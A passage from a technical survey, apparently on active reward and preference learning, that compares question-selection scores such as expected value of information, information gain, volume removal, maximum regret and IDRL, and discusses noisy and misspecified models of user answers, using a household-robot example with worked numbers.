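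Projection still selected questions about the two features. It did worse than the rival method that tried to reduce uncertainty about the best home, and when the available homes didn't differ in the two features, it did no better than asking at random. The program would have done better to give up on the risky homes and ask about the ordinary ones. Making the bad features worse also lowered projection's results towards those of random questions, because the program then needed even stronger evidence to recommend a risky home.

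Projection had a subtler problem when the questions revealed somewhat more about the two features. It tended to choose questions for which either answer would reduce the uncertainty a little, often too little to change the recommendation. With the best questions, one answer revealed almost nothing, but the other was strong enough evidence to justify recommending a risky home.

A small example in the dissertation shows the same weakness, although Cohn uses it to argue for projection. There are three equally likely reward functions and four plans. Three of the plans are risky: they earn 1, 2 and 3 points respectively, each under a different reward function, and lose 300 points under the other two. The fourth plan is safe and always earns 0. The ideal question asks the user to choose between the third risky plan and the safe one. The robot can ask only these two questions:

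| Question | Uncertainty left about the ideal question | EVOI |
|---|---|---|
| First risky plan or safe plan? | 0.67 bits | 0.33 |
| Second or third risky plan? | 0.46 bits | 0 |

If users who dislike both options equally pick at random, as Cohn assumes, Bayes' rule gives the entropies in the table, and projection selects the second question, not the first as Cohn concludes. If the user answers "third", the probability that the third plan is right rises from one third to two thirds. This removes a good deal of uncertainty, but the robot still can't risk losing 300 points, so it carries out the safe plan whatever the user says.

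Cohn recommends projection when the available questions include close matches for a wide range of policy questions and the best available question is nearly as valuable as the ideal one.

### What the robot can guarantee

Cohn proved a limit on how much value the robot can lose by projecting. If the answer leaves H bits of uncertainty about the ideal question, the most likely policy has a probability of at least 2⁻ᴴ. The robot can carry out that policy. It then makes the wrong choice with probability at most 1 − 2⁻ᴴ, and a wrong choice costs at most the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. So

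EVOI(q*) − EVOI(q) ≤ (1 − 2⁻ᴴ)(Vmax − Vmin)

Since no question with the same number of answers is worth more than q*, this also limits the loss compared with the best question the user can answer.

The limit is often too loose to be useful. In the household example, values range from 0 to 12 and the chosen question leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so the robot could lose up to 3.5 points. The ideal question is worth only 2 points, so even a question with no value would satisfy the limit. To guarantee a loss of at most half a point, the question would have to leave no more than about 0.06 bits.

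Projection therefore has no general guarantee for trajectory questions. There may be no set of short trajectories from a single state that closely matches the ideal policy question, and Zhang and colleagues' procedure considers only some of the possible sets.

The robot can still check the selected question by comparing its EVOI with that of the ideal question. In the household example, the selected question has an EVOI of 1.25 and the ideal question has an EVOI of 2, so the selected question achieves at least 62.5% of the best available EVOI. If the percentage is very low, the robot can calculate the EVOI of a few other questions before asking one.

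## Scoring questions by information or disagreement instead

To calculate a question's EVOI, the robot has to make a new plan for each possible answer. Many researchers avoid this work by scoring a question on how much the answer would tell the robot about the user, whether or not the answer would change the plan. These scores are usually faster to compute, but they can lead the robot to ask about something that hardly affects what it does.

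### Information gain

The most common of these scores is *information gain*, the expected fall in the entropy of the robot's belief:

IG(q) = H(ψ) − Σ Pr(j) H(ψⱼ)

Here ψⱼ is the belief after answer j, and H(ψ) = −Σ ψ(r) log₂ ψ(r). The household robot starts with four equally likely candidates, so the entropy of its belief is 2 bits. If it asks "Is it the kitchen or study, or is it the hall or leak?", either answer leaves two equally likely candidates. The entropy falls to 1 bit, so the information gain is 1 bit. If it instead asks the user to choose between D (repair the leak) and M (tidy all three rooms), the answer leaves three candidates with probability 0.75 and one with probability 0.25. The average entropy afterwards is 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

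A robot that maximises information gain would therefore ask the question that splits the candidates evenly. But that question has an EVOI of 1.25, while the choice between D and M has an EVOI of 2. If the user never makes mistakes, the information gain is the entropy of the answer, which is highest when all the answers are equally likely. It doesn't depend on how much the outcomes are worth, so both questions would have the same information gain if repairing the leak were worth 1,200 points instead of 12.

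Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, argued for using information gain to choose which trajectories a person should compare. They rewrote the score as

IG(q) = H(j) − Σ ψ(r) H(j | r)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which answer j it will hear. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the user's reward function, which comes from the user's hesitation or mistakes. A question scores highly if the robot can't predict the answer but the user can give it with confidence.

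### Belief change and disagreement

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, proposed two other scores in 2012, which Zhang and colleagues later used as rivals to projection. *Expected Belief Change* measures how far the answer should move the robot's probabilities. Wilson and colleagues kept a belief over policies, but for reward candidates the score is

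EBC(q) = Σⱼ Pr(j) Σᵣ |ψ(r) − ψ(r | j)|

The even split scores 1, because either answer changes all four probabilities by 0.25. The choice between D and M scores 0.75.

*Query by Disagreement* doesn't calculate what the robot would learn from each answer. The robot picks a possible starting state, draws two policies from its belief and simulates a few steps of each. It then estimates the average difference between the resulting trajectories:

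QBD = E[ Σₜ ( ‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖ + ‖aₜ − a′ₜ‖ ) ]

The robot adds up the distances between the two trajectories' states and between their actions at each step. If the total is above a threshold, the robot shows the user both trajectories. Otherwise it tries another starting state. Wilson and colleagues set the threshold high enough for their simulated expert to pick the right trajectory with probability 0.95. The method is quick and produces trajectories that are easy to tell apart, but a large difference in movement may matter little to the user.

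The researchers tested both scores on four standard control tasks, with a simulated expert who compared each trajectory with what a hidden target policy would do. On Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a steep hill, the robot needed more than 500 random questions to do as well as it did with 50 chosen by Expected Belief Change. Many policies for this task behave almost identically, so the robot often learned nothing from random pairs. Careful selection also helped a great deal in balancing a pole on a cart.

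On the other two tasks, it was only slightly better than asking at random. In Acrobot, where a two-link robot swings itself into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough to find the target policy. In a bicycle-balancing task, the researchers started every trajectory near a balanced position, where bad policies are easy to recognise. Expected Belief Change did slightly better than Query by Disagreement on every task except bicycle balancing, but took about ten times as long to compute.

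### Volume removal and the question with identical options

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, introduced *volume removal*. After answer j, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each candidate by Pr(j | r), then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Volume removal measures how much weight disappears before the rescaling. The remaining weights add up to Pr(j), so the expected amount removed is

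VR(q) = Σ Pr(j) (1 − Pr(j)) = 1 − Σ Pr(j)²

Sadigh and colleagues used this score to create pairs of trajectories for a simulated car. Their method learned the right reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't create their own trajectories.

However, Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the user the same trajectory twice achieves the highest possible score. The k answer probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/k and the score can't exceed 1 − 1/k. Any question with equally likely answers reaches this maximum. If both options are identical, the user has to pick one at random, so each answer has probability 1/2. The answer halves the weight of every candidate, and rescaling restores the original belief.

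Here are the scores for four questions in the household example. In the last one, the robot offers plan E (mop the leak and tidy a little) twice, and the user picks at random.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Belief change | Volume removed | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen or study, against hall or leak? | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| D or M? | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 2 |
| Is it the kitchen? | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
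| E or E? | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Volume removal ranks the useless question above the best one. The other two scores give the useless question zero, but they give the same score to the choice between D and M and the kitchen question, even though the kitchen question is much less useful.

Volume removal often works in practice because the search for the best pair of trajectories is imperfect. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the search tends to stop at another high-scoring pair, which may be informative. But it can also stop at two nearly identical trajectories. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* reports that volume removal often got stuck in its tests.

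A developer can detect the problem by calculating the selected question's information gain. If it is close to zero while the volume removed is close to 1 − 1/k, the answers are unpredictable only because the user would be guessing. Other signs are a belief that doesn't change after an answer and two options with the same features.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets. They drew 100 reward functions at random and simulated a user for each. The robot learned the reward faster on all four tasks when it chose questions by information gain. Letting users answer "about equal" improved volume removal, because identical options no longer had the highest score, but information gain still did better.

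They also recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, then compared the behaviour that the two learned reward functions produced. On average, people significantly preferred the behaviour learned with information gain, and they had also found its questions easier. This is good evidence for choosing information gain over volume removal, but the study didn't include EVOI.

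### When information is a good substitute for value

Choosing questions by information gain works almost as well as choosing them by EVOI if confusing any two candidates would be equally bad. Suppose a repaired leak is worth only 4 points and the robot can do just one job, so M and E are unavailable. Then every question that divides the four candidates into two groups has an EVOI of 1, so the robot may as well ask the most informative one.

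Information gain can also work better if the robot will ask more questions before it acts. With two questions, it could start with the even split and then find out which of the two remaining candidates is right. It would then know the true reward and could expect 6 points. If it started with the choice between D and M and the user answered "tidy", one more two-answer question couldn't distinguish all three rooms. The best it could then expect is 5.5. A robot that maximises the EVOI of each question separately would make this mistake, because it assigns no value to information that becomes useful only after the next answer.

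The strongest argument for information gain is that the robot may use what it learns for other tasks. Suppose that next week the robot has time to clean only one room and must choose among A, B and C. The answer to the even split would raise its expected value from 1 to 2. The choice between D and M would add nothing, because it gives no information about which room the user cares about. If the robot had to use one answer for both jobs, the even split would be worth 1.25 + 1 = 2.25 points, compared with 2 for the choice between D and M.

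A robot that knew about both jobs could discover this by adding up the EVOIs. Information gain is most useful when the robot doesn't know what it will have to do later. It also takes less computation, because the robot can score a question with Bayes' rule alone once it knows how the user would answer under each candidate reward function.

These advantages help explain why robotics researchers still use it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies it to reward functions represented by neural networks, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses it to choose pairs of trajectories. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) combines it with designing the environments where the robot's questions take place. With 10 simulated users, this combination found the true reward function within 15 rounds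 of questions, faster than the methods it was compared with.

But learning as much as possible about a reward function isn't always the best preparation for a new environment. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) note that information gain gives equal weight to all parameters of the reward function, even those that affect only a few rare trajectories. It also doesn't account for which situations the robot will face after training. For instance, a person might compare trajectories in a simulator before the robot uses the learned reward function in the real world.

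Ellis and colleagues let the designer supply a function f(r, r′) that measures how similarly two reward functions behave in the situations that matter. The robot then asks the question with the highest value of

Σ Pr(j) E[ f(r, r′) | j ]

where r and r′ are two independent draws from the belief after answer j. The score is high if the reward functions that survive the answer agree about what matters, even if their parameters differ. The researchers tested three versions of f, which compared predicted answers, rankings of trajectories and a standard distance between reward functions. In tests that included a simulated assistive robot and a language task, they report improvements over information gain of up to 85% in learning rewards that transfer to new domains. The method does require some knowledge of the new domain, which a designer may not have.

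### Looking for the costliest confusion

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose questions by how bad it would be to mistake one reward function for another. For each pair of candidates r and r′, the robot finds the best policies, π and π′. In the form that Ellis and colleagues give, the score is

MR(r, r′) = ψ(r) ψ(r′) [V(π, r) − V(π′, r) + V(π′, r′) − V(π, r′)]

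The bracket adds what a user with reward r would lose under π′ to what a user with reward r′ would lose under π. The robot picks the pair with the highest score and asks the user to compare the two policies or the trajectories they produce. The score multiplies the losses by the probabilities of r and r′, so it requires a probability distribution over rewards, unlike the worst-case methods of Regan and Boutilier.

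In the household example, a pair of rooms scores (4 + 4)/16 = 0.5, while a room and the leak score (4 + 12)/16 = 1, so the robot correctly chooses to ask about the leak. But it can only offer plans that are best for a single candidate, so it might ask the user to choose between A (clean the kitchen) and D. Users who care about the study or the hall would find both plans worthless. If they picked at random, the question would have an EVOI of 1.25. To get the full 2 points, the robot would have to offer M, which is not the best plan for any one candidate.

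Wilde and colleagues measure each loss as a fraction of the best value the user could have had. This makes the score independent of the scale of the rewards, but it hides how much is at stake. Every pair of household candidates would have the same score, because missing a 12-point repair and missing a 4-point clean room both count as a total loss.

The researchers compared their method with Bıyık and colleagues' information gain in three simulations, each repeated 200 times with 10 questions. They measured the error in the learned weights and the *path error*, which is how much worse the robot's path is than the best path by the user's standards.

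In a driving task with four features, information gain learned more accurate weights than maximum regret, but both methods produced equally good driving by the end. With more features, maximum regret did better: its path error was close to zero after eight questions, while the median for information gain was still about 5% after ten. In the third task, a mobile robot had to cross a space with 18 areas that the user might want it to use or avoid. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, even though both methods learned the weights equally badly.

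Wilde and colleagues also checked whether a good result in one driving scenario predicted good results in others. Path error in training had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in new scenarios, while error in the weights had a correlation of only 0.28. So a reward function whose weights look close to correct may still produce bad driving elsewhere, though one with almost perfect weights worked in every scenario. In the mobile-robot task, neither error predicted performance on new routes, since learning about the areas along one route reveals little about those along another.

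### Learning which policy is better

A robot could try to learn which policy is best instead of learning the whole reward function. This wouldn't help in the household example, because each candidate has a different best plan. Information about the best plan is the same as information about the reward, so the robot would still choose the even split. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* makes the more general objection that it matters little which policy is best if the leading ones have nearly the same value.

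Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), therefore asks about the difference in value between two policies:

1. Draw several reward functions from the belief and find a good policy for each.
2. Choose the two policies, π₁ and π₂, with the most uncertain difference in value.
3. Ask the question whose answer gives the most information about V(π₁, r) − V(π₂, r).

If the belief is Gaussian, the greatest uncertainty means the largest variance, and the most informative question is the one that leaves the least variance. In the household example, the difference in value between A and B has a variance of 8, while the difference between A and D has a variance of 36, so the robot concentrates on A and D. The choice between D and M would leave a variance of about 2.7, the even split 20, and the kitchen question 24. Ranking the questions by remaining variance gives the same order as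 ranking them by EVOI, because the variance reflects how many points are at stake.

A reward that both policies collect cancels out when their values are compared. For example, every household plan crosses the doormat, so the doormat's reward doesn't affect the difference between plans. In the paper's example of a robot that collects food, ignoring items that both policies collect and items that are out of reach cuts the number of questions from four to two.

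A harder test used two simulated robots, called Swimmer and Ant, that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement. The researchers then measured *regret*, the gap between the learned policy's value and the best one possible, after 20 questions:

| Method | Regret for Swimmer | Regret for Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
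| IDRL, updating its policies 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updating its policies once | 7.6 | 12 |

Random questions and information gain both did much worse than IDRL because they spread their questions along the whole corridor, including parts that didn't help improve the policy. IDRL first asked about clips near the start, where the robot was, and moved on as the policy improved. But IDRL took about 40 hours with 20 updates, compared with two or three hours for the simpler methods. Using a single update cut this to about 20 hours for Swimmer and 10 for Ant.

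The advantage was much smaller in other tests. In a simple driving task, IDRL was only a little better than information gain. On eight standard robot-control tasks with neural-network reward models, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few. The researchers also warn that a method designed to find a good policy for one environment may not be the best way to learn a reward function for others.

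### Value against disagreement in action questions

The most direct comparison with EVOI comes from Cohn and colleagues, who in 2011 studied questions of the form "What would you do in this state?" They compared Expected Myopic Gain (EMG), which maximises EVOI, with *Active Sampling*, a method that Lopes, Melo and Montesano had proposed in 2009. Active Sampling asks about the state where the reward candidates disagree most about the best action. If no two actions tie, its score for state s is

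AS(s) = −(1/m) Σₐ [ pₐ log pₐ + (1 − pₐ) log(1 − pₐ) ]

where m is the number of actions and pₐ is the probability that action a is the best one in that state. The score takes no account of how likely the robot is to reach the state or how much a wrong action would cost.

The researchers first used Puddle World, a 21 × 21 grid with two regions that might attract or repel the robot. The experiment had 2,500 candidate reward functions, and the simulated user always answered with the best action. The researchers varied the discount factor γ and measured how much value the robot was still losing after each of five questions.

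EMG did best on the first question at every discount factor, as the theory predicts. At γ = 0.2, where only the next few steps matter, it stayed well ahead, and Active Sampling did no better than random questions. At γ = 0.9, the setting Lopes and colleagues had used, EMG was also ahead on the second, third and fourth questions.

At 0.99, however, Active Sampling did better on the fourth and fifth questions. Each EMG question was the best one to ask if the robot had to act immediately afterwards, but the questions were less useful as a sequence. At 0.999, EMG did better again. A robot that will stay near its goal for a very long time loses little by touching a puddle on the way, and EMG's questions were mostly about finding the best place to stay.

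The second domain was a driving simulation with 1,000 reward candidates and infinitely many states, so each method could score only a random sample of questions. EMG had to plan for each possible answer, and Active Sampling scored a question about 200 times faster. Active Sampling therefore found better questions when the robot had less than about three seconds to choose. With more time, Active Sampling stopped improving and EMG found better questions.

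Cohn and colleagues also tried a hybrid, in which Active Sampling ranked 16 questions and EMG scored as many of the top-ranked ones as time allowed. For a single question, the hybrid matched or beat both methods at every time limit. When the robot asked a series of questions with about two seconds for each, the hybrid again beat both, though EMG alone with twice the time did better from the third question onwards. So a robot can use a quick score to make a shortlist, then run the slower calculation only on the questions in it.

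### Information about the reward against information about mistakes

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) compared the two aims using the same kind of question. The robot chooses a starting state, and an expert shows it what to do from there. The expert is more likely to take better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. *Reward-EIG* chooses the state where the demonstration should give the most information about the reward, while *PAC-EIG* chooses the one where it should give the most information about the robot's own mistakes.

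PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The robot's goal is a policy whose regret is below a small number ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In each state, PAC-EIG labels each alternative action as no better than the robot's choice, better by less than (1 − γ)ε, or better by at least that much. The threshold is (1 − γ)ε because losses of that size at every step, discounted by γ, add up to ε. A question's score is the expected information its answer gives about all these labels.

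Bajgar and colleagues prove that this method reaches its goal after a finite expected number of demonstrations. This is because at least one state offers some minimum amount of information until the policy is reliable enough, and the robot's total uncertainty about the labels is limited. But the bound on this number is far too loose for planning. For a grid with 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, ε = δ = 0.1 and a fairly reliable expert (β = 4), it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations.

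The methods needed far fewer in practice. The experiments used 16 random versions of each grid. On a 10 × 10 grid with only two possible starting states, the expert gave one action at a time. A version of PAC-EIG that weights each mistake by how often the robot expects to visit the state reached zero regret by step 50. Reward-EIG and the unweighted PAC-EIG had higher regret. Asking about mistakes therefore worked best when the robot gave little weight to mistakes in states it would rarely visit.

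On an 8 × 8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, the two approaches did equally well at learning the reward and at reducing regret. Almost every part of the grid mattered, so learning about the reward was also a good way to improve the policy.

An earlier method failed in a similar way to volume removal. It had the robot ask for demonstrations where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. The test grid contained a "jail" that the robot could never leave, so all actions there were equally good and the expert chose among them at random. The robot asked about the jail every time and learned nothing, but with either of the new scores it found an optimal policy within 10 steps.

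Some researchers choose questions to learn about the specific quantity they need. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians which of two sets of patient outcomes is better. It selects the comparison expected to reveal the most about a treatment's average effect on the patients of interest, rather than about every detail of the clinicians' preferences.

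All these scores need a good estimate of the robot's uncertainty, which is hard to get in large environments. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with QVIRL, which learns a belief over *Q-values*. A Q-value is the value of taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. Calculating rewards from Q-values takes one step, while the reverse calculation requires solving the whole planning problem.

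In small grids, QVIRL with Reward-EIG learned almost as well from up to 30 questions as a much slower method that samples from the exact belief. The researchers also tested Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with a continuous state, where the robot chose among 100 possible starting states for each demonstration. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, which looks for states where the robot's policy risks a large regret, both did much better there than random questions. The researchers did not test PAC-EIG on Lunar Lander, so the evidence for its advantage over Reward-EIG comes only from small grids.

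## Allowing for wrong answers and a wrong model of the user

People misread questions, press the wrong button and change their minds. A robot that assumes perfect answers rules out every candidate reward function that conflicts with an answer, and later answers cannot restore them. If its response model allows for mistakes, an answer only makes some candidates less likely. The robot then learns less from each question, but it can recover from a wrong answer.

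### Two models of mistakes

Viappiani and Boutilier analyse two response models. In the *constant-error model*, the user picks each of the k − 1 options other than their favourite with the same small probability ε, so they pick the favourite with probability 1 − (k − 1)ε.

Suppose the household robot offers D (repair the leak) or M (tidy all three rooms), and users choose wrongly 10% of the time. Applying Bayes' rule, the robot now multiplies the probability of each candidate that fits the answer by 0.9 and the probability of each of the others by 0.1. It still carries out the plan the user picks. A wrong pick gives the user nothing, so the EPU falls from 5.25 to 0.9 × 5.25 = 4.725, and the EVOI falls from 2 to 1.475.

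In the *logistic model*, mistakes are more likely when the options are close in value:

Pr(πⱼ | r) = exp(γ V(πⱼ, r)) / Σ exp(γ V(πᵢ, r))

The sum runs over the options πᵢ in the question. The parameter γ, which robotics papers usually write as β and call "rationality", measures how reliable the user is. It is not the discount factor. At γ = 0 the user picks at random, and as γ grows the chance of a mistake approaches zero. With two options whose values differ by z, that chance is 1/(1 + exp(γz)).

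If γ = 1, a user who cares about a room wrongly picks D about 4.7% of the time, because the mistake costs 3 points. A user with a leak would lose 12 points by picking M, and does so only about six times in a million. Here is how the three models interpret the same answers:

| Response model | Chance of a leak after "tidy" | Chance of a leak after "repair" | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 100% | 2 |
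| Constant, 10% errors | 3.6% | 75% | 1.475 |
| Logistic, γ = 1 | 0.0002% | 87.5% | 1.89 |

The constant-error model suits accidental slips, and the logistic model suits difficult judgements. The two models also rank questions differently. If users err at a constant rate, "E or D?" is still as valuable as "M or D?". Under the logistic model with γ = 1, the EVOI of "E or D?" is only 1.71, because E and D are closer in value than M and D, which makes the choice harder for every user.

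The household robot doesn't need to know the user's exact error rate if that rate is constant. M and D are the best pair to offer at any rate up to 30%, and the robot should carry out whichever the user picks. Above 30%, an answer of "tidy" leaves enough doubt about the leak that E is the safer plan. Above about 45%, E is best after either answer, so asking doesn't improve the robot's choice, even though the answer still carries a little information.

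Frequent errors also make learning slow. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated a decision-maker who chose correctly only 60% of the time. The program needed about 100 rounds to produce a preliminary estimate of the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

### Which guarantees survive

Without errors, the best set of k policies to recommend is also a best question, and adding a policy never lowers the EUS. With constant errors, adding a policy can lower it, because the user has one more wrong option to pick. Suppose the household robot adds A (clean the kitchen) to M and D, and users pick each wrong option 10% of the time. The EUS falls from 4.725 to 4.475, so the best question with up to three options has only two. Without errors, the EUS would rise from 5.25 to 5.5.

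For this reason, Viappiani and Boutilier compare sets of *at most* k options. They prove that the best such set to recommend is still a best question with at most k options. EUS still has diminishing returns, but it is no longer monotone, so the usual greedy guarantee fails. A randomised greedy method from Buchbinder and colleagues guarantees, on average, at least 1/e (about 37%) of the best EUS and EPU. For the household robot, this guarantee is 1.74 points, less than the 3.25 it would get without asking.

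With logistic errors, EUS loses its diminishing returns as well, but there is a limit on how much the errors can cost. For two options whose values differ by z, the expected loss is the size of the mistake times its probability:

loss(z) = z / (1 + exp(γz))

If z is small, the user often errs but loses little. If z is large, a mistake is costly but rare. To find the worst case, set the derivative to zero, which gives

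(γz − 1) exp(γz) = 1

Dividing both sides by e gives (γz − 1) exp(γz − 1) = 1/e. The *Lambert W function* solves equations of this form: W(y) is the number w for which w exp(w) = y. So γz − 1 = W(1/e), which is about 0.2785. The condition also says that 1 + exp(γz) = γz exp(γz), so the largest loss is

1 / (γ exp(γz)) = (γz − 1)/γ = W(1/e)/γ ≈ 0.2785/γ

In this worst case, the user picks the wrong option about 22% of the time. No user can lose more than this on average, so a mixture of users can't either, and the limit holds for any belief. For k options, the limit is W((k − 1)/e)/γ, which is about 0.46/γ for three options and 1.1/γ for ten.

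The same bound, W((k − 1)/e)/γ, limits how much EPU is lost by asking the best recommendation set as a question instead of the best question. With logistic errors, no question has a higher EPU than the best question without errors, whose EPU equals the best EUS without errors. Logistic errors lower that EUS by at most W((k − 1)/e)/γ.

| | No errors | Constant errors | Logistic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
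| Is the best set to recommend a best question? | Yes | Yes, among sets of at most k | Within W((k − 1)/e)/γ |
| Is EUS monotone? | Yes | No | No |
| Does EUS have diminishing returns? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guaranteed share of the best EPU for k = 2 | 75% (greedy) | 37% on average (randomised greedy) | 75% minus the loss limit divided by the best errorless EUS (greedy) |

In the last case, the robot builds the question greedily as if users never made mistakes. For the household robot with γ = 1, the guaranteed share falls from 0.75 to 0.75 − 0.2785/5.25, or about 0.70, but the greedy question, "E or D?", achieves 96% of the best EPU.

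The limit on the loss also guarantees a minimum EVOI. Without errors, the greedy pair has at least half the best EVOI, and logistic errors lower this minimum by at most 0.2785/γ. For the household robot, the guaranteed EVOI is therefore at least 0.72 points, and the actual value is 1.71.

Actual losses tend to be smaller than the limit. Viappiani and Boutilier calculated the loss for every pair of flats in a database of 187. With γ = 10, the average loss was 0.0087 and the largest was 0.0238, below the limit of 0.0278.

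In further simulations, the program chose questions as if users never erred but allowed for logistic errors when it updated its belief. Also allowing for errors when choosing questions gave no advantage. With three flats per question, the greedy method found the best flat after about five questions at γ = 20 and twelve at γ = 5. On a larger set of 506 homes, a few of the greedy runs at γ = 5 got stuck on a home that wasn't the best. Query iteration did well on this set, although it has no guarantee comparable to the greedy method's.

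### When heavy noise changes the best question

Viappiani and Boutilier's example with five products shows where the equivalence breaks down. The products' values lie between 0 and 1, and these are the best pairs:

| Response model | Best pair to recommend | Best pair to ask about | EVOI of the best question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 0.124 |
| Constant, 10% errors | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 0.091 |
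| Logistic, γ = 10 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4, tied with 3 and 4 | 0.112 |
| Logistic, γ = 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 0.020 |

Products 3 and 4 are the most extreme, since each has one good feature and none of the other. Customers' values for the two differ the most, so they are the easiest pair to choose between. Even so, when γ = 1, the customer with the strongest preference picks the wrong one 27% of the time, and the other pairs are harder. Products 1 and 2 are better to own on average, but asking customers to choose between them has an EVOI of only 0.005, a quarter of the best question's.

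The theorem still holds, because the EUS of the best recommendation is within 0.015 of the EPU of the best question, which is below the limit of 0.279. But the limit is about 14 times the best question's EVOI, so even a completely useless question would fall within it. A developer should compare the limit with the EVOI before relying on it. They can't judge this from γ alone, because its effect depends on the reward scale. For example, γ = 1 means heavy noise for these products but fairly light noise for the household plans.

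### When the response model is wrong

All these results assume that the robot knows how its user makes mistakes. Suppose the household robot assumes an error rate of 10% when it asks "D or M?" and carries out the plan the user picks. If the real rate is different, its calculation doesn't change, but the real average gain does:

| Real error rate | EVOI the robot calculates | Real average gain |
|---|---|---|
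| 0% | 1.475 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.475 | 1.475 |
| 20% | 1.475 | 0.95 |
| 40% | 1.475 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 1.475 | −0.625 |

Above about 38%, the robot would do better not to ask. It can't tell this from its own calculation, because an EVOI calculated from a single model is never negative.

Asking the same question again may make the robot more confident in the wrong reward. Suppose a user with a leak thinks "repair" means calling an expensive plumber, and so always answers "tidy". The robot treats the answers as independent, each with a 10% chance of error. The probability it assigns to a leak falls from 25% to 3.6% after one answer, 0.4% after two and less than 0.05% after three. It calculates an EVOI of 0.13 for asking the second time, although this user will answer "tidy" again.

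*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) separates such modelling errors from ordinary noise and wrong responses. In its example, a person chooses between gambles according to cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. If the program instead assumes a standard model such as expected utility, the person's honest answers lead it to rule out their true preferences.

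The robot can also be wrong about which options the user considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who picks a flashy package because they had no real chance to evaluate a cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the best available choice for the worst possible one and shifts its belief towards the opposite of the true reward.

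Limited attention can have a similar effect. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models an answer as depending partly on the difference in reward and partly on a tendency to favour one response. The weight on the reward varies with how hard it is to attend to each question. The paper gives an example in which fitting the usual logistic model to such answers reverses the true order of the rewards.

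The harm done by a slightly wrong model of the user depends on the kind of error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when a robot learns from demonstrations and actions are continuous, the learned reward can have a very large error even if the person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the robot's model in every state. In the proof, the person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

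More encouragingly, they also proved that if the probabilities of actions respond smoothly enough to the reward parameters (a condition called strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in those parameters is at most proportional to the average error in the model of the person. To test this, they recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the way people played, the error in the learned reward fell steadily.

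This is good evidence that better models of people help. But the researchers measured error in the reward parameters, and they note that in some environments a small error in these parameters can lead to much worse behaviour.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurt reward learning far more than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot that assumes the person's choices are just noisy concludes the two rewards are about equally good. It avoids this mistake if it knows the person is short-sighted.

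Carefully chosen questions can also lose their advantage when real people answer them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* used simulated answers for its main experiments, but also tried preference labels from many crowdworkers. On the crowdworkers' labels, none of the methods did better with actively chosen questions than with random ones. The paper's method was designed for a single annotator, so this result doesn't test methods that model differences between people.

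### Making questions easier to answer

One remedy is to ask questions people are unlikely to get wrong. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking the user to compare 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would split the range in half, but the user couldn't see the difference. A robot that calculates information gain or EVOI with a logistic model avoids this question because the model predicts that the user would guess.

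In the researchers' simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to fewer wrong answers than choosing them by volume removal, particularly early on. In a study with a real Fetch robot, 12 people also found these questions easier to answer. The researchers suggest a further penalty for options that differ in several features at once, so that the robot favours questions about one clear difference.

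The assumed model of noise in the user's answers determines which questions the robot treats as easy. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) notes that a common model with a constant noise parameter favours options that are far apart. Other models ignore the distance, or assume that people become less reliable as the options get further apart. A developer who picks one of these models without testing it on people may end up with questions that the model rates as easy but people find hard.

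Another remedy is to let users answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues extend the logistic model for two options, with values V₁ and V₂ to the user:

Pr(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + V₂ − V₁))

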